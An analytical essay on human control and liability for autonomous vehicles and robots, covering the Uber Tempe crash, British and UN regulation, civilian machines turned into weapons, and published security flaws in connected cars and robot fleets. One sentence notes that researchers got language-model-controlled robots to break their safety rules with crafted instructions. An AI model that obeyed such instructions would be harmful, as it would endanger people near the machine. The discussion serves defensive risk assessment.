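*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (Suryana, Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues, 2024), a study of Tesla users, sorts a driver's reasons into four levels. A driver may have a moral reason to obey the rules, a strategic one to get home, a tactical one to overtake and an operational one to steer left. Separating the levels helps to show where a car goes wrong. For example, a robotaxi that takes the fastest route through a construction zone responds to its passenger's wish to get home but not to the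 workers' interest in being safe.

Responsibility for driverless vehicles can be as spread out as responsibility for autonomous weapons. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) mentions governments, regulators and manufacturers as well as drivers. It combines questionnaires with measurements of how people drive, which is sensible because drivers may feel in control when they aren't.

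The clearest example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes while Rafaela Vasquez supervised from behind the wheel. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), the software registered a "vehicle" 5.6 seconds before the crash but didn't alert Vasquez. Federal investigators found that it then kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing.

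Uber had also disabled the system's emergency braking, which Vasquez thought was still on. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says Uber did this to avoid clashes with human intervention.

Vasquez had enough time to stop. At about 43 mph, a car travels more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 55 metres. But Vasquez was looking at a screen. She says Uber had told her to monitor its Slack messages continuously, and Uber says she was supposed to do so only when she wasn't driving.

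Vasquez met some of the tests for a weapons operator, since she had the authority to intervene and a working brake pedal. But she lacked an accurate understanding of the system, and no warning drew her eyes back to the road. The tracking condition failed because neither the software nor Vasquez responded to a person in the road. Tracing is more complicated because the people at Uber who knew that the emergency braking was off weren't in the car, and Vasquez didn't know.

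Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The head of the NTSB called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that hadn't put safety first. This looks like Elish's moral crumple zone, though not a pure case, since an attentive supervisor could have saved Herzberg's life. Even if Vasquez deserves some blame for looking away, that doesn't make Uber's arrangement an adequate form of control. Supervisors can be expected to look away sometimes during 19 uneventful minutes of automated driving, and Uber was in a much better position than Vasquez to plan for it.

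### Who answers under the British Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of the responsibility from people in cars to companies. Before the government authorises a self-driving car, a company has to take responsibility for how the car drives. The Act calls this company, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, the authorised self-driving entity. A robotaxi without anyone ready to take the wheel also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys and deal with problems.

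Some cars will drive themselves only part of the time. While the system is in control, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. That protection ends if the car requests a handover and the person fails to take over within the time allowed. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

If a British robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus, the regulator would therefore pursue the companies rather than a passenger. It can fine them, order them to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Companies and their managers can be prosecuted for hiding or falsifying safety information. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, people injured by a car that was driving itself can claim from its insurer without proving that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover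 the money from the manufacturer.

This deals with compensation better than with blame. If a car kills somebody even though its makers tested it honestly and told the regulator everything, there may be nobody to convict. That seems acceptable for a rare accident, and better than convicting whoever was nearest. However, the Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because it treats a car as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, and that was her job.

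The Act also sets a stricter standard than the benchmark in the American crash studies. Ministers must write the safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still fail the British standard. The full scheme depends on further regulations, and the government has been aiming to introduce it in the second half of 2027.

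### The UN regulation of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs lists the regulation as UN Regulation 185 and says it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Separate UN rules deal with cybersecurity.

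Regulation 185 has been adopted but is not yet in force. Under the 1958 treaty behind these regulations, governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so it should take effect in early 2027 at the earliest. The forum adopted a second text alongside it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes both but calls them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

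The regulation will let an authority approve a type of vehicle, but each country will still decide whether, where and on what terms a company may run a driverless service. The United States hasn't joined the 1958 treaty, so the regulation won't bind California. The ban on freeway driving there lasts until Waymo shows the state that it has fixed the problem.

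## Learning from civilian machines already used as weapons

Waymo's crash record covers accidental harm, but people have also used cars, drones, a police robot and pagers to hurt others on purpose. These cases are the best available evidence on *conversion*, turning a civilian machine into a weapon by adding a payload or changing its use. We can compare them by asking who had the machine, whether anyone added anything to it, whether the attack needed a network, whether the machine chose its target, and what law applied.

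The hypothesis to test is that converting civilian machines into weapons has so far depended mostly on physical possession or access to the supply chain, and not on remote takeover. If so, rental checks, locks and careful purchasing deserve most of the attention from anyone protecting a fleet. If attackers have been able to take over machines remotely, network security matters more.

### Vehicles driven into crowds

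*Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 324 attacks since 1964 in which drivers deliberately ran into members of the public. The 270 attacks between 2013 and July 2025 killed 480 people and injured 2,757. In the worst attack, in Nice in 2016, a man drove a large truck through a holiday crowd and killed 86 people.

In a vehicle ramming, the driver chooses the victims, and the vehicle needs no added parts or network connection. Ordinary criminal law covers such attacks. For example, prosecutors charged a man with assault with a deadly weapon for trying to run down two Jewish worshippers in Los Angeles in 2018.

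The driver needs the vehicle, but often for only a few hours. Jenkins and Butterworth found that attacks with rented or stolen vehicles, particularly large ones, are more lethal. Six such attacks that they mention (in Nice, New Orleans, Barcelona, Berlin, Toronto and New York) killed about 145 people, or 30% of all the deaths in those 270 attacks. Rental companies therefore have a chance to stop some of the worst attacks, although Jenkins and Butterworth say it is difficult to check who rents large vehicles.

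The totals depend heavily on how an attack is defined. Jenkins and Butterworth leave out attacks on people the driver knew, on officials, on other vehicles and on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. TRENDS's *Hostile Vehicle Attacks* includes domestic violence and fights, while the Combating Terrorism Center's *Into the Crowd* counts only terrorist rammings in North America and Europe, and finds 18 between 2014 and March 2025. Under all of these definitions, though, a person at the wheel had possession of the vehicle.

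### Commercial drones in war

The Islamic State armed small shop-bought drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and both armies in Ukraine have since done the same on a much larger scale. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in May 2025 that drones had caused 80% of battlefield damage, according to a paper from Japan's Ministry of Defence. That figure includes drones built as weapons, so we can't work out from it how much of the damage converted civilian drones caused.

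In these cases, an army or armed group adds a weapon to a drone it already has. A pilot usually steers the drone by radio and picks the target, and the rules of war apply as they would to any other weapon.

### Ukraine's truck-launched attack

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used drones launched from trucks parked inside Russia to attack bombers at several air bases, some thousands of miles from Ukraine. The Russian drivers who had brought the trucks reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. According to Articles of War's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025), pilots controlled the drones through Russia's civilian mobile phone networks.

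Sources differ on whether the drones themselves were converted civilian models. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says Ukraine is believed to have adapted commercially available drones. An SBU source told Ukrinform's *Source* that the service's own engineers had developed and made them specially. The SBU has an obvious reason to say it built the drones itself, but it is also in a position to know. Either way, the trucks, the phone networks and the autopilot software, which hobbyists use, were civilian.

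People seem to have chosen the targets. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) quotes an SBU statement that some drones lost their signal and continued under AI control along a preplanned route to a "specifically designated target". Chatham House cites reports that the Ukrainians used old museum aircraft to train software to find the bombers' weak spots. If both accounts are right, the software decided where to hit a bomber but not which bomber, much like a Bumblebee finishing its dive on its own. Nobody outside the SBU has said how many drones finished their attacks under AI control.

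Even the damage is hard to pin down, although the aircraft were parked in the open and satellites photographed them afterwards.

| Source | Destroyed | Other aircraft hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 | |
| American officials | About 10 | Up to 10 |
| Janes, from satellite images and video | 12 | 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged |

The first figure is from the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* and the second is from Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Ukraine claimed to have destroyed more than three times as many aircraft as Janes could confirm.

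The bombers were plainly military objectives, so the legal question is whether Ukraine could use civilian trucks to reach them. Articles of War concludes that the rules of war are surprisingly permissive about this. A civilian truck becomes a military objective once an army uses it to fight, but the law doesn't forbid the army from using it. The law does prohibit perfidy, which means killing or injuring enemies by falsely leading them to believe that the law protects someone or something, but many uses of civilian objects fall outside that rule. The unwitting drivers raise a separate problem, because the law is much stricter about using civilians than about using their property.

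### The Dallas police robot

In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and then barricaded himself in a parking garage. After long negotiations, police killed him with an explosive carried by a remote-controlled robot. PBS's *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say* (2016) reported that experts called this a first.

The police added the explosive to a robot already in their possession, and an officer controlled it over a link. In the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (2016), Arthur Holland Michel said that such robots "do not make decisions on their own". The article also pointed out that the size and force of the blast were hard to predict, a drawback unrelated to autonomy.

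Existing American law already covered the case. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, said that the constitutional test is generally the same for a robot, a gun or a fist, and depends among other things on whether the person targeted posed an imminent threat. According to Fortune (2016), the law professor Ryan Calo also saw no new legal issue, though he found the episode unsettling.

The argument since then has been about future cases. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, quoted Calo as saying that the time to get nervous would be when police use of robots became routine. The institute feared this would happen because using robots is so safe for the police. It also gave the opposite argument, that officers who aren't in danger are less likely to panic and shoot somebody needlessly. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police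 use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, but reversed the decision a week later after protests.

Both arguments about safety seem right, but they apply to different decisions. Distance probably helps an officer who is deciding whether a suspect is holding a gun or a phone. It helps less when a police chief is deciding whether to negotiate for hours more, because a robot lets the chief stop negotiating and attack with little risk to officers. A sensible policy would therefore restrict who may order such an attack more tightly than who may operate the robot.

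### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria, most of them carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to Reuters' *Pager attacks on Hezbollah approved by Netanyahu* (2024). In November Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told his cabinet that he had approved the pager attack. DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024) described this as the first explicit Israeli claim of responsibility.

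Hezbollah had the pagers when they exploded, but Israel had controlled where they came from. According to press reports summarised by Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, in Articles of War's *Well, it Depends* (2024), Israel set up a shell company in Hungary, which obtained a licence to make a Taiwanese brand's pagers. Hezbollah ordered 5,000 through an intermediary. They arrived with explosives inside, and months later somebody sent the signal that detonated them.

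The attack on Hezbollah's pagers is the closest recorded case to the misuse of a whole fleet, because one command detonated thousands of identical devices from one supplier. The pagers had no sensors for selecting targets. Israel had chosen the customer and relied on Hezbollah to give the pagers to its own people. Nobody could check who was holding each pager or standing beside it when the signal went out, and two of the people killed were children.

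### Whether the pagers were illegal booby-traps

Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II, which Israel has joined, bans booby-traps and "other devices" in the form of apparently harmless portable objects if they are "specifically designed and constructed" to contain explosives. The ban applies regardless of the target, and lawyers disagree about nearly every part of it.

They disagree first about whether the pagers were booby-traps. A booby-trap works unexpectedly "when" a person does something apparently safe. If "when" means "because", a device set off by a distant signal doesn't qualify. Brian Finucane, writing in Just Security, replies that "when" refers only to time, as do the equivalent words in the French and Spanish texts, so it is enough that the pager exploded while its owner was carrying it. Remotely triggered pagers might also be "other devices", but those have to be "manually emplaced",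 and Cohen and Shany doubt that posting something to the enemy counts.

The most disputed words in Article 7(2) are "designed and constructed". Sari (2024), in *On Law, Cake and Booby-Traps*, points out that the article omits "adapted", which appears in the treaty's general definition of a booby-trap. He infers that the ban covers objects built as bombs from the start but not ordinary objects altered later. The British, American, Australian and Dutch manuals support this reading, as do the drafting records, which refer to "prefabricated" booby-traps suitable for mass production. Lucas Roorda objects in Opinio Juris' *Is it Cake* (2024) that it opens a gap in the law, contrary to the Protocol's purpose.

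Sari's narrow reading of the text is the better one, but it doesn't clear Israel. He accepts that a device built from ready-made circuit boards and batteries can still be prefabricated. If a company that Israel controlled produced the pagers by the thousand with explosives in them, they look prefabricated even on his reading. Finucane reaches that conclusion while accepting the American view that soldiers may adapt objects. William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, wrote in Articles of War's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* that early reports suggested the ban covered the pagers once somebody had sent the arming signal. Sari reaches no verdict because reports of how the pagers were made are inconsistent.

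Cohen and Shany also argue that the pagers were not "harmless" because, in their reading, the word means an object with no military application, and Hezbollah bought these pagers for military communications. They found an early draft of the rule that expressly excluded military equipment. But the draft may count against them, because the states left that exclusion out of the treaty they adopted. A pager on a kitchen table also looks harmless to a child, whatever its owner uses it for.

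Even if Article 7(2) doesn't apply, the attack had to satisfy distinction and proportionality. Cohen and Shany suppose that Israel expected 5 to 10% of the people holding pagers to be civilians. They compare this with firing missiles of which 5 to 10% go astray, and conclude that the attack wasn't necessarily disproportionate. With 5,000 pagers, that share would be 250 to 500 civilians. The comparison favors the attack, because a stray missile may land in a field, whereas a pager that explodes in a civilian's hand injures that civilian. Their conclusion depends heavily on whether the real share was near that range, which no public evidence settles.

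No court has settled the dispute either, but Ireland (2025) told the treaty's other members that the attack was in "apparent violation" of Article 7(2).

### Armed robot dogs and humanoids in 2026

Robot dogs began as civilian products or research projects, and armies have been putting guns on them for several years. Chinese state media have shown them carrying machine guns in exercises, and commercial models from the Chinese company Unitree have also appeared in the army's exercises, according to Forbes BiH's *Kineski robotski psi naoružani su raketama i mijenjaju budućnost ratovanja* (2026). *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree based its most successful designs on work that the US military had helped to fund. In February a Chinese arms manufacturer offered foreign buyers a four-legged robot armed with anti-tank missiles. A person remains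 involved in the decision to fire.

In May the Pentagon cleared field trials of 14 robot dogs called CODiAQ, which carry grenade launchers or shotguns, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. Each has one operator with a handheld controller, but walks and navigates on its own. The robots also have "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" modes, and 24 Kanal doesn't make clear whether either includes firing. In a video described by the Ukrainian magazine Focus, the software draws a red square around an object before the gun fires. This shows that the robot can mark a target, but not whether a person or the software decided to shoot.

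Humanoids are further behind. On 3 December, Chinese state television showed one from the arms company Norinco crawling, placing a dummy charge and gesturing to three robot dogs. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026) reports that Norinco says the robot can patrol by itself, but the demonstration relied on a person in a motion-capture suit and no independent party has verified the claim. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) reports that the US Army is also backing a humanoid.

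A Unitree dog with a rifle on its back is a converted civilian machine, but Norinco, an arms company, designed its humanoid for soldiers' work. So these robots are mainly an example of armies buying weapons. None of the reports describes one killing anybody, although Focus mentions a Ukrainian soldier's account of robot dogs in the fighting near Lyman in spring 2026.

### Testing the possession hypothesis

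| Case | Who had the machine | Anything added? | Network needed? | Who chose the target? | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle rammings | The attacker, as owner, renter or thief | Usually nothing | No | The driver | Criminal law |
| Commercial drones in war | An army or armed group | A weapon | Usually a radio link | Usually the pilot | Rules of war |
| Dallas, 2016 | The police | An explosive | A control link | The police | Constitutional limits on police force |
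| Pagers, 2024 | Hezbollah, after Israel had controlled production | Explosives | Yes, for the signal | Israel chose the customer, and nobody chose each victim | Rules of war, perhaps Article 7(2) |
| Truck-launched drones, 2025 | The SBU had the drones, and unwitting drivers had the trucks | A weapon | Yes, Russian mobile networks | People, apparently | Rules of war |
| Armed robot dogs, 2026 | Armies and arms companies | A gun or launcher | A control link | An operator, as far as is known | Weapons review and the rules of war |

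The hypothesis holds in all six rows. Most of the attackers used a network, but only to send commands to machines they already controlled or had tampered with. The SBU used Russia's phone networks much as any customer would. The SBU also deceived the person in charge of the machine, a route the hypothesis leaves out. A delivery company that accepts parcels without checking them is vulnerable to the same deception.

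Some counterexamples fall outside the table. In 2008 a 14-year-old in Łódź, Poland, used a home-made remote control to switch tram points and derailed several trams. He never had possession of the trams or the tracks. About a dozen people were hurt, according to press accounts at the time. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant damage themselves. It is a mixed case because the plant was cut off from the internet, so somebody probably had to carry the software in.

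Security flaws have left other civilian machines open to misuse without anybody getting hurt. In February 2026 an engineer found that he could control about 6,700 strangers' robot vacuum cleaners and told the manufacturer, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. A serious flaw in a widely used factory robot had no known victims when TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* described it.

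So "mostly" is the right word in the hypothesis, rather than "never". The hypothesis also groups together two routes that differ in scale. Someone who rents a truck has one machine, while whoever controls a supplier can prepare thousands at once and leave them with their owners until the day of the attack. This second route is as bad as a remote takeover and possibly harder for the owners to detect.

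### Why the past may be a poor guide

The cases in the table are famous ones, and attacks become famous when they succeed in public. The table would miss a hacked car's crash that passed for an ordinary accident, or an attempted hack that a company stopped and had little reason to announce. The choice of cases also slightly favours the hypothesis, because anyone looking for "converted" machines will tend to find ones that somebody modified in a workshop. In war, the people who know how an attack worked are usually the attackers or the victims, and neither can be relied on for the details.

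Until recently, attackers also had few driverless fleets to take over. If five large fleets had each run for three years, and each fleet had a 10% chance every year of a takeover that hurt somebody, the chance of no such takeover would still be about one in five (0.9 to the power of 15). A clean record over such a short time is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

The need to possess a vehicle has also protected the public, because it exposes attackers to a danger that someone steering a stranger's car from another country wouldn't face. Jenkins and Butterworth counted 350 people who took part in rammings, of whom 96 (about 27%) died. They suggest that this danger helps explain why rammings haven't multiplied as aircraft hijackings did around 1970. None of the 225 hijackers of 1968 and 1969 died, but 21 of 120 did in 1972. Hijackings then fell steeply, although airports also began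 screening every passenger.

Most people who drive into crowds could not take over a machine remotely. In the richer countries, 77% of the attackers had no known motive or seemed mentally disturbed, and many apparently acted on impulse. State intelligence services spent more than a year preparing the pager and truck-launched drone attacks, and such services are the most likely to try a remote takeover. Starting one may not be especially hard for them. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on a new database of robots' security flaws, most of which an attacker can exploit without touching the machine.

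## Assessing whether a networked fleet could be taken over

To judge whether someone could take over a given fleet through its network, an assessor needs to ask:

1. Who can send commands to the machines?
2. Which functions do those commands reach?
3. Can the safety systems on board refuse them?
4. How many machines share the same route of access?

The answers usually differ from one route of takeover to another. Waymo's remote agents can do little more than advise its taxis, but whoever controls a driverless fleet's software updates can change how every car in it drives.

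More people can often send commands than an operator expects. They may include the maker's engineers, the operator's staff, the suppliers of apps and cloud services, and the seller of any device the owner has added. In the University of Gothenburg's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* (2026), researchers warn that the security gaps have moved from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services around it. McRae (2026) reports in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that more than a third of the software flaws in connected cars come from such outside services. An assessor who inspected only the car would miss both these flaws and the people who can send commands from outside it.

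A safety system protects against harmful commands only if the person sending them can't switch it off. Suppose someone orders a delivery robot to drive down a flight of stairs. A sensor that detects the drop may stop the robot, and this works well if the sensor cuts the motors through a separate circuit. But if the sender can install new software on the computer that reads the sensor, they can remove the check.

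### Locating, disabling, misleading and steering

News reports tend to call any successful intrusion a "hack" or a "takeover", which blurs four outcomes that do very different amounts of harm.

| Outcome | What the intruder achieves | Does on-board collision avoidance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | Learns where the machine is or has been | No |
| Disabling | Stops the machine or keeps it from starting | Only by avoiding a crash while it stops |
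| Misleading | Gives it false information, so that it makes a bad decision itself | Yes, if its own sensors can contradict the information |
| Steering | Controls its speed and direction | Yes, unless the intruder can switch it off |

Misleading a machine is the easiest kind of takeover to overlook because every part of the machine may be working properly. In Austin, a Waymo with working brakes and steering passed a stopped school bus because an agent gave it the wrong answer by mistake. Somebody with the agent's access could do the same on purpose. Researchers have also used carefully worded instructions to get robots controlled by language models to break their safety rules.

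### Where misuse could come from

An insider, unlike the intruder most people picture, already has the right to be in the system. Curry points out in *Hacking Subaru* that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off any alarms, because this is part of the job.

The maker or operator could also misuse its own fleet. Neither has an obvious motive, since doing so would probably ruin its business, but a government may be able to compel either one. RSIS (2026), a Singapore policy institute, treats vehicles with over-the-air updates as a national-security concern partly for this reason. The argument applies to any country that exports connected machines and to the government of the place where they operate, though it is usually raised about Chinese makers.

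In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and a hostile update could spread just as fast.

The four questions need separate answers for each of these sources. Good passwords, for example, may keep out an intruder but not a maker that controls the servers.

### The Jeep in 2015

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway from miles away. Fortune (2015) reported that the driver, a *Wired* journalist, had volunteered. According to PBS, the researchers turned on the wipers and then cut the engine, which forced him to stop while lorries sped past. They could also disable the brakes, but could steer the car only in reverse and below a certain speed. They estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable to the same attack.

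NHTSA (2015) records that the mobile carrier closed the long-range route into the vehicles on 22 July, and that Fiat Chrysler reported a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles the next day. The regulator had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file. *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes the company as saying that none of its vehicles had ever been unlawfully hacked remotely in the real world.

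Repairing the cars themselves took much longer, because owners had to install the new software from a USB drive or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about 75% of the vehicles had been repaired by spring 2016 and nearly 99% by July 2017.

### Flaws in owners' accounts

Several later groups of researchers got in through the websites and accounts that owners, dealers and staff use. According to The Drive, a flaw in Kia's web portal in 2024 let researchers locate, unlock and start millions of cars, but not reach the brakes, steering or immobiliser. Dark Reading's *Millions of Kia Vehicles Open to Remote Hacks via License Plate* reports that Kia fixed the flaw in mid-August.

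A flaw in Subaru's systems let Curry and Shubham Shah find, unlock and start any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could also see where each car had been over the past year, to within five metres. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report in November 2024, and Curry says nobody had exploited it maliciously.

In *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US*, Eaton (2025) describes gaining administrator powers over the systems of more than 1,000 dealerships through an unnamed carmaker's dealer portal. Eaton found it possible to "take control over any customer car", though "control" here seems to mean the functions of an owner's app, such as unlocking the doors, and not driving. CyberInsider reports that the carmaker fixed the flaws within a week. Mexico Business News' *API Flaws in Automaker Portal Expose Data, Enable Car Control* reports that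 the carmaker found no evidence that anyone had exploited them earlier.

Shah and Curry's latest finding is the most relevant to the question of shared access. According to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*, they gained the same powers as owners at two unnamed carmakers whose login systems came from the same supplier. Buying cars from both companies would therefore not have protected a fleet operator. Both carmakers fixed the problem about two hours after the researchers reported it in early 2026. In the test, the researchers started and stopped a parked car's engine with the owner standing beside it, which does not show that they could cut the engine of a car on a highway.

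Flaws in a car usually take longer to fix than flaws on a company's servers. PCA Cyber Security, a team based in Hungary, tracked a Volkswagen ID.4, recorded a conversation in it and operated its heating, wipers and sunroof. The attackers had to be within Bluetooth range, and somebody had to accept the pairing. Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation* reports that Volkswagen was still rolling out updates to hundreds of thousands of cars 18 months later. Volkswagen says its customers' safety was never at risk. That is reasonable for the brakes and steering, but someone hiding from a violent former partner may not feel safe in a car that a stranger can track.

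### Devices that owners add

A carmaker can secure its own systems but cannot control what a dealer or owner fits afterwards. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* examined six add-on systems for controlling a car by phone and found critical flaws in three of them. A malicious phone app could unlock, immobilise or start the car. The study estimates that more than two million vehicles are exposed, and every owner has to update the device by hand.

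An add-on also caused the clearest real case of disabling on a large scale. An ignition interlock is a breath-testing device that keeps a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. *The After-market Achilles' Heel* (Maimon and Robb, 2026), written for the vehicle security company Upstream, reports that a cybersecurity incident at an American provider in March 2026 disabled about 150,000 of these devices across 46 states for around eight days. The devices have to check in regularly with the provider's servers and lock by default when they can't, so no intruder had to send a command to each one. An assessor should therefore also ask what a fleet does when commands stop arriving.

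### The Norwegian bus test

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, tested a new Yutong electric bus from China and a three-year-old VDL electric bus from the Netherlands at an isolated site inside a mountain. The results in Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* answer most of an assessor's questions about the Yutong.

Yutong can send the bus software updates and diagnostic commands over the mobile network. It can also access the control system for the battery and power supply, so "in theory" it could stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter doesn't report that anyone could steer the bus remotely, and the bus's cameras aren't connected to the internet. The bus's critical functions have only one connection to the outside world, which makes it easy to isolate them or hold back an update for inspection. The finding could apply to about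 850 Yutong buses in Norway, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025).

Ruter's experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use. Someone other than the maker might have exploited these vulnerabilities, which the platform's provider has since fixed.

The test showed that Yutong has the access, but not that anyone there has a working command to stop a bus. RSIS goes further than Ruter, writing that the access allows Yutong to disable the buses "at will". Ruter found no evidence of misuse, according to Møller. A Yutong spokesperson, cited by Fortune (2025), said the data is encrypted and used only for maintenance and improving the service, which addresses concerns about surveillance but not about stopping the buses.

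The VDL bus can't receive updates over the air, so Ruter considered it less interesting. But this also means VDL can't fix a software flaw remotely, so repairs could be as slow as they were for the Jeeps.

### Robots that strangers could move

Some flaws in commercial robots went further than those in car accounts, because outsiders could move the machines. An engineer who only wanted to drive his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller gained control of thousands of them. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his credentials also gave him access to the cameras, microphones and floor plans of machines in 24 countries. DJI says it had already found the flaw, and it issued fixes on 8 and 10 February 2026. He could steer machines across the fleet, but they could hardly injure anyone.

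A flaw in a large fleet can sound worse than what anyone has demonstrated. Modern Robotics describes a researcher who bought two Shark vacuum cleaners and used one to control the other. He also saw replies linked to the command feature for about 674,000 serial numbers, but he didn't take over those machines. SharkNinja fixed the flaw in July. Similarly, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a fleet open to "remote takeover", but the main harm it reports is access to 13 million private conversations.

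Larger robots deserve more concern even when fewer are exposed. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, gained full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid from within Bluetooth range, including the computer that runs its movement. An on-board check offers little protection if the intruder controls the computer it runs on. Laflamme says the attack could spread from robot to robot, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. In August, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the fixed versions remained unverified. Unitree released new software in September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it.

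Armed forces and security teams use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog. Spain's cybersecurity agency warned that someone on the robot's local network could steer it or shut out the real operator, and the agency listed no fix.

The new database of robot flaws suggests that they are often fixed slowly. Only about half of its robot-specific records (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. By its own analysis, the group behind the database found that 81 of the robot flaws could have serious physical effects, but this is not a count of attacks.

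### Fleets that stopped by accident

One evening in spring 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. There were no reported injuries.

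Separate faults can't plausibly explain why 100 taxis failed on the same evening. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing that evening, the chance of all 100 failing would be 1 in 10^300. The failures must have shared a cause, though the police statement doesn't establish whether it was software, a server or something else.

Waymo's stoppage during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 had a different shared cause, a limited supply of human attention. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. Waymo explained in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that so many cars asked at once that the replies came late. The weapons operator with ten machines faced the same queueing problem. An assessor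 who looked only at software would miss this shared dependence on people.

In July 2026, holiday gridlock in San Francisco left Waymos idling until their batteries ran out, and the stranded cars blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

These incidents show that a single cause can disable many driverless cars at once, and an intruder might be able to create such a cause deliberately. None of the incidents was a takeover, and the cars stopped instead of driving into anyone.

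### Modelling a city full of disabled cars

Nobody has seen thousands of connected cars stop at the same moment, so researchers have simulated it. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an attack disables cars at random and that each one stops immediately in its lane. A road is blocked if the stopped cars line up so that no other car can pass between them.

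Take a two-lane road one kilometre long, with six disabled cars in each lane. Two cars in different lanes block the road if they stand within 14 metres of each other. Any one pair has about a 2.8% chance of doing so, and there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, so

chance of a blocked road = 1 − (1 − 0.028)^36 ≈ 64%

Vivek and colleagues then applied their formula to every street on a map of Manhattan. The street network broke into disconnected pieces at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, or about 30% of all vehicles on the road in moderate traffic. This would cut many people off from hospitals and fire stations. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars in total, over 95% of the street links stayed open, though a neighbourhood could still lose most of its roads by chance.

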